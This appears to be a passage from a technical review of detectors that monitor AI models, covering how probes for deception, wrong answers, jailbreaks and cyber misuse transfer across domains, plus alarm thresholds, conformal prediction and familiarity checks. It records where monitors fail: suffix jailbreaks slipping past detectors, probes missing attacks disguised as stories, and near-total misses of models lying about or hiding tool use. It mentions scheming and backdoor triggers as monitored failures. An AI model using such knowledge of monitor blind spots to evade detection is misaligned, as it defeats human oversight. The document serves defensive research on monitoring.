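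A detector can run only if the source and target have a common set of features, which a mapping provides. But the mapping doesn't ensure that those features indicate the same label in both. For example, lines of code needed no mapping between Safe and Velocity, but its relationship to the label was reversed between them.

Anchors work as well as they do because a developer can give two models the same prompt, so each anchor supplies a known pair of activations. Two domains have no such pairs, because a trivia question and a long coding session are never the same example. To pair honest and deceptive cases across the two, a developer would need labels in both.

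## One detector trained on many domains

If a detector trained on one domain fails on the next, an obvious remedy is to train it on many domains at once. Reports that this works can mean either that the detector does well on new examples from its training domains, or that it does well on a domain absent from its training data. The first is enough for a team that can label examples whenever its model takes on a new kind of task, but monitoring situations that nobody anticipated requires the second.

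Four of the studies in earlier sections trained pooled detectors, but only two of them tested both claims.

| Pooled detector | New examples from its training domains | A domain left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues: linear probe for wrong answers | Slightly worse than seven separate probes | Clearly worse than a probe trained on the target, in all seven cases |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*: linear probe, ten datasets | About as good as the best single-dataset probe | Not tested |
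| Zhao and colleagues: circuit classifier, three tasks | Close to the single-task scores on two tasks, lower on the third | Not tested |
| Hopkins and colleagues: fine-tuned lie detectors | AUROC of 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.75, barely above prompting alone |

Probes trained on several domains at once mostly worked on those domains, but they performed much worse in both tests on domains left out of training. A pooled probe can succeed on its training domains by combining unrelated signals, so success there is weak evidence that it will work on new ones.

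### Forty-one training datasets and three unseen tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both claims on a much larger scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They gathered 49 datasets of right and wrong answers and sorted them into 17 kinds of task. They set aside three kinds for testing (short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion), which left 41 datasets for training. The main model was Llama-2-7B-chat, and the probes read the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token of each answer.

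A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained on the large collection in three ways. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the eight test datasets. "Asking the model" means prompting it to judge whether the answer is correct. The last column is for a model fine-tuned on the same data as the probes.

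| Training data | Logistic probe | Mass-mean probe | Asking the model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| The same, plus other datasets from the target's task | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| The same, plus the target dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 85.2 |

Pooling raised the logistic probe's accuracy on unseen tasks by about 15 points, which is good evidence that the tasks share some signal. Adding other datasets from the target's own task raised accuracy by only another 2 points. Adding the target dataset itself raised it by nearly 8 more, so even datasets from the same task were a poor substitute for the target dataset.

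Some of that last gain may come from learning to recognize GPT-4's writing style. More than half of the logistic probe's improvement between the first row and the last comes from the two summary datasets, where its accuracy rose from 64% to 90% and from 81% to 96%. When a dataset had no ready-made wrong answers, the researchers usually had GPT-4 write convincing false ones. A probe trained on such summaries could learn to tell GPT-4's style from that of the original writers. Recognizing style might also have helped on unseen tasks, but it is a less likely explanation for the results on Story Cloze, a set of short stories that each come with a right and a wrong ending. Both probes scored above 70% on Story Cloze without training on it, compared with 66% for asking the model.

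The number of training tasks mattered more than the number of examples from each. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. They also used 100 labelled examples from each dataset to choose the attention heads, so the method needed more than ten labelled examples per dataset. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues found that adding more transcripts of the same kind of lie eventually made transfer slightly worse.

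Fine-tuning benefited even more from variety. With one training task, the fine-tuned model did worse than the probes on unseen tasks, but with all 14 it did much better. The detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned on lies improved very little on types of lies they hadn't seen, perhaps because they learned from far fewer settings or because wrong answers have more in common with one another than lies do.

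An accuracy of 70% would still be poor for a monitor. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the better probe scored 73.9%, only about one percentage point higher than asking the model. The probes judged answers supplied by the researchers rather than the model's own mistakes. All the models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters.

### One predictor for hundreds of software projects

Software engineers have tried pooling many more domains, in a universal defect model trained on 1,385 open-source projects. They first had to put the metrics on a common scale, so they grouped projects whose metrics had similar distributions and replaced each value with its rank within the group. A file longer than 90% of the files in its group gets the same value whether it has 300 lines or 3,000.

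The universal model did about as well as models trained within each project, and it gave similar results on five projects outside the collection. But its average AUROC was only 0.61, rising to 0.64 when the engineers added facts about each project, such as its size and programming language. Adding those facts corresponds to giving a probe an extra input that identifies the domain.

Krishna and Menzies (2017), in *Bellwethers*, took the opposite approach and looked for a single project, which they call a bellwether, whose data could train a model for all the others. They trained a model on each project, tested it on all the others, and kept the project with the best results. They found bellwethers for three of the four prediction tasks they tried, including defect prediction, but not for predicting how long issues stay open. A few hundred examples per project were usually enough for the search.

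When Krishna and Menzies tested on the latest version of each program, a model trained on the bellwether predicted bugs at least as well as one trained on the program's own previous version. The targets were not entirely new, however, because the search for a bellwether needs labels from every project and had already used earlier versions of the target programs.

Majumder, Krishna and colleagues, in *How to GENERALize Across Many Software Projects?*, tested the idea on projects that had no part in the search. They started with 756 Java projects. Comparing every pair would take more than half a million tests, so they clustered projects with similar metrics, found a bellwether in each cluster, and then compared only the winners, level by level, until one project remained. In each run, they kept a random tenth of the projects for testing. The median results on those projects, in per cent, were:

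| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project chosen by the search | 84 | 4 | 90 |
| All training projects pooled | 87 | 20 | 69 |
| The test project's own data | 94 | 5 | 91 |

The model trained on the chosen project raised far fewer false alarms than the one trained on the pool, with nearly the same recall. Majumder and colleagues do not report AUROC, so part of this difference may come from how the two models' thresholds were set.

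The recall scores also vary widely around the medians. The middle half of the scores spans 36 points for the chosen project, compared with 11 for local models. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so in at least a quarter of the tests the shared model found no more than 64% of the bugs.

The researchers needed several models, though fewer than a dozen, when they forecast the "health" of 1,628 projects using measures such as commits per month. They suggest choosing a model for a new project by following the tree of clusters down to the projects most like it. This approach would work for activations only if similar-looking domains shared a rule, and they often don't.

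### Fifty labels from the new project

A new project may not need borrowed data if it can quickly produce enough of its own. Shrikanth and Menzies (2021), in *Assessing the Early Bird Heuristic (for Predicting Project Quality)*, noticed that most buggy commits in 240 GitHub projects came early in the project's life. They therefore trained predictors on at most 25 buggy and 25 clean commits from a project's first 150. The predictors used only the number of lines a commit adds and the length of the file before the change.

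The table gives median results for logistic regression on later releases. TCA+ is the alignment method described in an earlier section.

| Training data | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own early commits, two features | 78 | 25 | 0.73 |
| A bellwether's early commits, two features | 85 | 34 | 0.73 |
| A bellwether's whole history | 76 | 33 | 0.67 |
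| TCA+, with 300 commits from a bellwether | 70 | 50 | 0.61 |

A model trained on up to fifty of the project's own commits ranked later commits as well as one trained on the best borrowed data, and it raised fewer false alarms. The borrowed data also worked better when it came from the bellwether's early commits and was limited to the two features.

The labels may have contributed little to the ranking. In a related comparison, an untrained rule that flags every commit adding more lines than the median had an AUROC of 0.70. The early-data predictor had the same AUROC but flagged 28% of clean commits, compared with 48% for the untrained rule. So the main benefit of the labels may have been a better threshold.

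### How many labels a probe needs

Fifty labels go much further with two features than with the thousands of numbers in an activation. A simplified calculation shows how much further. Suppose a mass-mean probe learns from $n$ deceptive and $n$ honest examples. The activations have $d$ independent dimensions, each with standard deviation $s$ within a class, and the true class averages are a distance $\delta s$ apart. Each estimated average is slightly wrong in every dimension, so the difference between the two averages contains an error with a squared length of about $2ds^2/n$. This error tilts the probe away from the best direction and lowers its AUROC to about

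$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1 + 2d/(n\delta^2)}}\right)$$

With $\delta = 2.33$, unlimited data would give an AUROC of 0.95. Smaller samples give:

| Dimensions | 10 per class | 25 per class | 100 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a probe, because *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found fewer than 200 effective dimensions in Llama's activations. A new domain would then need a few hundred labelled examples, or fewer if the two classes are farther apart. These figures are only a rough guide, because real activations vary more along some dimensions than others and a logistic probe can exploit this.

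Data from other domains can reduce the number of labels a new domain needs, because there is less to fit. If earlier detectors supply ten candidate directions, the new detector only has to fit ten weights. With 25 examples per class, the formula then gives an AUROC of 0.94 instead of 0.80, provided that the ten directions contain the new domain's signal. They may not, as Azizian and colleagues found with six directions. Yoo and Skapars succeeded with 8 to 15 components on average, but they needed labels from the new domain to choose them.

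Testing also requires held-out labels. With 25 examples of each class, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.12, and with 100 of each, the margin is about 0.06. Most of the effort goes into collecting deceptive examples, since honest ones are easy to collect in most domains.

### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. These test prompts were mostly ordinary computer code, with a request for help with a cyberattack before, within or after the code. The table gives percentages for three ways of combining the activations from different tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, with weights that depend on the activations. A rolling-window probe takes the same kind of average over every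 run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
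| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens. If 100 tokens in an attack prompt score +5 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, while the highest ten-token window still averages +5.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each window in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 900,000 windows would trigger an alarm 59% of the time. When the researchers trained a probe with attention but took the maximum at test time, it caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, and another variant flagged 82% of those prompts.

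A missing signal therefore explains little of the failure on long prompts. The rolling-window probe was trained without long prompts, yet it did nearly as well on them as the attention probe trained with them. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

Neither remedy helped much against attacks that unfold over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of them, and its training data contained only 41 examples. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. They also combined the probe with a text monitor by sending the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either detector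 alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### A million labelled chunks

Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) used far more training data in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe monitors the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, while the model works as an agent. The probe is a recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It reads one layer at every token and carries forward a summary of earlier tokens, so it can use context without averaging over the whole session.

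The training data came from 52,387 conversations drawn from real use, vendors, and a synthetic "campaign" in which an automated attacker tried to get models to help with cyberattacks. A language model split each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk by answering a fixed series of questions about a written policy. This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks.

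The researchers compared the probe with text monitors, including one based on the language model Kimi K3. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On the test set, the percentages were:

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1 | 92.6 |
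| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, but only slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any. The probe also had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 received only a prompt describing the policy. On single requests from an outside benchmark, the probe detected 79% of harmful requests and Kimi K3 detected 76%, but the probe wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless requests, compared with 2.9% for Kimi K3.

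Alfano and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the training data matters independently of its quantity. They trained one probe on about 325,000 chunks from the synthetic campaign alone and another on about 316,000 chunks from all the sources. They scored both probes with a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on the campaign | Tested on real use and vendor data |
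|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| All sources | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Training on many sources barely lowered the probe's score on the campaign. On the other sources, the campaign-only probe's score fell to 0.698, while the mixed probe scored 0.836, which is 0.138 higher. But those sources were unfamiliar only to the campaign-only probe. The mixed probe had trained on them, so its score supports the first claim about pooling and not the second.

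Some differences between training and test sessions within the campaign lowered scores only slightly. For most of the synthetic sessions, realistic data is easier to gather if a language model invents the results of the agent's commands. The researchers tested a probe trained on such simulations on sessions where the commands actually ran. It scored 0.892, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on real execution. On simulated sessions, the two probes scored almost the same. Developers can therefore collect much of their training data without building a working computer system for every scenario. Changing the source of the conversations lowered scores more. On sessions generated by Beam, a probe trained on DeepSeek's sessions scored 0.897, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own.

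Alfano and colleagues' detector kept improving with more labels, with no clear plateau up to a million chunks. Liu and colleagues found that ten examples per dataset were enough. The results are compatible because Liu and colleagues tested simple linear probes on unseen tasks, while Alfano and colleagues tested a recurrent network on new sessions from the same sources. A large dataset can teach a flexible detector finer distinctions within familiar domains without preparing it for unfamiliar ones.

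Both companies' probes cover one defined harm, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The labels for the Reflection AI probe all follow one written policy, regardless of where a session comes from, which limits concept shift. Deception datasets don't share a common policy. Alfano and colleagues expect that covering each additional harm, such as help with biological weapons, will require new training data, policies and tests. They also leave open whether the probe would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade it.

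## Alarm thresholds, rare misbehaviour and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which don't depend on the alarm threshold. A threshold that suits one domain can produce too many false alarms for reviewers to handle in another, even if the detector ranks cases equally well in both.

### Rare cases and shifted scores

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for harmless responses and 3.6 for deceptive ones, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC is above 0.99. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless responses and 90% of the deceptive ones.

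If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 90 of them and also flags about 1,000 harmless responses, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. This share is the precision. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of responses that are deceptive, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate. On a test set that is half deceptive, the same probe with the same threshold has a precision of 99%.

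Now suppose that a change of format moves every score up or down by 1 in a new domain:

| Scores in the new domain | Harmless responses flagged | Deceptive responses flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| All higher by 1 | 9% | 99% | 1% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.04% | 61% | 58% |

The AUROC is the same in every row. When scores rise, reviewers read about 93 false alarms for each real one, up from 11. When scores fall, the alarms look much more reliable, but the probe misses 39% of the deceptive responses, which reviewers would not learn from reading the alarms.

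Studies therefore need to report precision and recall for each domain as well as AUROC. Nobody knows how common deception is, but researchers can measure $R$ and $F$ and calculate precision for several plausible rates. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, precision in the original domain falls below 1%.

Real shifts can be larger than the one in the example. *CyberCane* (2026) set several phishing detectors to flag 1% of harmless emails, then tested them on a newer collection, where they flagged 20% to 23% of the harmless emails. Even with thresholds that allowed no false alarms on the validation emails, the best of these detectors flagged 8.9% of the new harmless ones.

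### Resetting the threshold

In the example, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 fully offsets the rise in scores. Developers can choose the new threshold using only harmless transcripts. If they aim for a 1% false-alarm rate using 1,000 of them, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a case where this remedy should work well. Its detector looks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) by tracking how often the model accepts words proposed for it in advance. The normal acceptance rate differs between mathematics, code, chat and summaries, so a single threshold doesn't suit all four, but the average rate for triggered inputs is far below the normal range in each.

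The results are less clear for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. They also reset the thresholds using other prompts from real users. The table gives percentages for a linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve kinds of attack.

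| Model | Real users' harmless prompts flagged, curated threshold | Attacks detected, curated threshold | Attacks detected after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

The reset brought false positives back to about 3–5%, but the probe then missed far more attacks. Much of its apparent success had come from flagging too many inputs. When false positives were limited to 1%, it detected only 19% to 42% of attacks, although its average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95.

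Averages also hide kinds of attack that a detector misses almost entirely. Another detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for attacks that add an adversarial suffix to a request, yet caught 0.2% of them at the reset threshold. This can happen when the attacks all get similar scores. If every attack scored higher than exactly 93% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.93, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch none. On Llama-2, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of these attacks from 11% to 100%.

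Tehabsim and colleagues fixed this blind spot on Llama-3 by replacing 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with ones built like the suffix attack. Detection of that attack rose to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attack and cut the average for the others from 47% to 10%.

In the worst case, resetting the threshold leaves a detector that catches almost nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on attacks hidden in documents. One of them, ProtectAI-v2, scored harmless documents so highly that limiting false positives to 1% required a threshold at the top of the scale, where it missed 98% to 99% of attacks. A threshold set on harmless data can keep false alarms from overwhelming reviewers, but checking that the detector still catches misbehaviour requires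 labelled examples of it.

### What a false alarm is worth

The right threshold depends on how much a review costs compared with a miss. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, ranked 26 defect predictors this way on 67 software releases. One of the measures was

$$\text{cost} = \frac{FP + 15\,FN}{N}$$

where $FP$ is the number of clean classes flagged, $FN$ is the number of bugs missed and $N$ is the total number of cases, with a class counted once for each of its bugs. Published estimates put the cost of a missed bug at 15 to 50 times that of an extra check, so 15 is the most cautious choice. These are average costs on the two collections, using the best-ranked classifier for each method:

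| Method | Jureczko | AEEEM |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Genetic program that penalises misses 15 to 1 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| Standardised cross-project (logarithms and medians) | 2.92 | 1.49 |
| Pooled data, no adjustment | 4.70 | 1.31 |
| Random guessing | 3.84 | 2.48 |

Flagging everything had the lowest average cost on both collections. The genetic program ranked slightly higher overall, but only because the ranking uses each method's place on each release and ignores the size of the gaps. On two further measures, which account for how much code developers must inspect, no predictor did significantly better than the trivial baseline. The ranking by cost was also almost uncorrelated with a ranking based on AUROC, the F-measure and two similar measures (rank correlation −0.047).

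This result follows mostly from the relative costs and how common bugs are. If a miss costs 15 times as much as an unnecessary review, any class whose chance of a bug is above 1 in 16, or about 6%, is worth reviewing. About 34% of the classes in the Jureczko data have bugs, as do 17% of those in AEEEM. A predictor can therefore save money only by finding classes with a risk below 6%, and these predictors were not good enough at that.

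When deception is rare, the earlier conclusion about flagging everything reverses, but the result still depends on how bad a missed deception is compared with a wasted review. Suppose the probe from the example scores 100,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, and a missed deception is again as bad as 15 wasted reviews. Having no detector is then as bad as 1,500 wasted reviews, and flagging everything wastes 99,900. The probe's total is about 1,150 in its original domain and about 9,200 after scores rise by 1, so the shift takes it from modestly better than having no detector to about six times as bad. But if a missed deception were as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, the probe's total would be slightly lower after the shift (10,300) than before it (11,200), because it would miss one deceptive response instead of ten.

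Few developers publish how they weigh misses against false positives. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, this would mean treating a missed attack as 100 times as bad as a false positive.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the chance of a false alarm without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a developer scores 999 harmless transcripts and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If the next harmless transcript is exchangeable with these, meaning that every order of the 1,000 was equally likely, then its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. It therefore has exactly a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten and so scoring above the threshold (ignoring ties).

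Transcripts from different domains are not exchangeable, so the guarantee for a threshold calibrated in one domain does not hold in another. In the example above, the false-alarm rate was 9% instead of the guaranteed 1%. The guarantee also covers only harmless transcripts, so it does not limit how many deceptive ones the detector misses.

Azizian and colleagues applied conformal prediction to their probes for wrong answers. They trained on six tasks, tested on the seventh, and aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct. They compared the probe's default threshold with standard conformal prediction and with a version designed for multiple tasks.

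| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. The multi-task version was much safer but rejected three quarters of the right answers. Its guarantee assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the calibration tasks. To get enough calibration tasks, the researchers randomly split the real tasks into groups of 1,000 examples, and groups from the same task resemble each other far more than they would resemble a new task. The multi-task version's better result may therefore be due more to its extreme caution than to its guarantee.

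Reweighting can help when unlabelled prompts from the new domain are available. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give more weight to calibration examples that resemble those prompts, and report more reliable coverage on MMLU than with standard conformal prediction. The approach suits covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. When the domains are far apart, strict reweighting may produce a prediction set that includes every possible answer, which is valid but useless, so the method limits the weights.

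### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether an input resembles its training data, and treat its own score with suspicion if it doesn't. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance for this,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is an average training activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. If two uncorrelated numbers in the activation have standard deviations of 10 and 1, being 10 away from the average in the first gives a distance of 1, and being 10 away in the second gives a distance of 10. *AdaptiveGuard* measures the distance to the average safe and the average unsafe input, and flags a prompt if even the smaller distance is above a threshold.

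*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that such distances measure familiarity rather than confidence in an answer. A detector based on them can therefore miss a lie that looks familiar or flag an honest answer that looks unfamiliar.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations look unusual when it misbehaves. They trained models to answer normally when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with normal answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors' average AUROCs were between 0.89 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks but only 0.53 on judging sentiment, although the model had also learned the faulty rule for sentiment. No detector worked across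 all the models and tasks.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added two measures of unfamiliarity to its score, the Mahalanobis distance of its activations and the text's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the words are according to a model trained on safe conversations. The table gives the percentage of failures detected at thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

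| Failure absent from training | Guard model alone | With both familiarity measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The reported averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include a test set of familiar failures. Over the seven unfamiliar test sets, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. The combined monitor does better on average, but it misses nearly all deception about tools, which is among the failures that matter most for a model working as an agent. Perplexity helps little there because a few odd words barely change the average over a long conversation.

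Familiarity measures can also raise many false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance cut this to 7.6% without changing detection of the other failures. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't test whether the added data also makes those look familiar.

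### Passing cases to a second reviewer

False alarms do less damage if they only trigger a closer look. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers considered these detection rates too low for a system whose alarms directly affect users. But a probe used as a first filter can work with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, and at that setting it catches far more of the high-stakes conversations.

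They sent the cases whose scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged its scores with the original ones. With the same amount of compute, the combination did better than either detector alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell between the high-stakes and harmless scores. If one case in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median would fall in the middle of the harmless scores, and the language model would be sent typical harmless cases.

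Two fixed thresholds avoid this. When Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they accepted prompts that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to Flash. One pair of thresholds beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, again with wide margins of error. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased errors.

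A fixed threshold still performs differently when the domain changes. Suppose the probe in the example passes every response scoring above 2.33 to a reviewer, which confirms 90% of the deceptive responses it reads and 5% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the probe and the reviewer make independent mistakes. The reviewer then reads about 1% of all responses, and 62% of the final alarms are correct. If scores rise by 1 in a new domain, the reviewer reads 9% of responses and only 16% of the final alarms are correct.

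A second reviewer may also add little. The detector in *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) called on a language model in 31% of cases. This doubled the average cost and raised the average delay from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, but improved the F-measure by only 0.004.

A reviewer who sees only uncertain cases can't correct confident mistakes. For example, a probe that has learned to detect fiction prompts may give a lie outside fiction a very low score, so the reviewer never sees it. Sending unfamiliar inputs to the reviewer as well would catch some of these mistakes. But in a domain as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, the reviewer would also receive nearly every harmless response until developers added examples from that domain.
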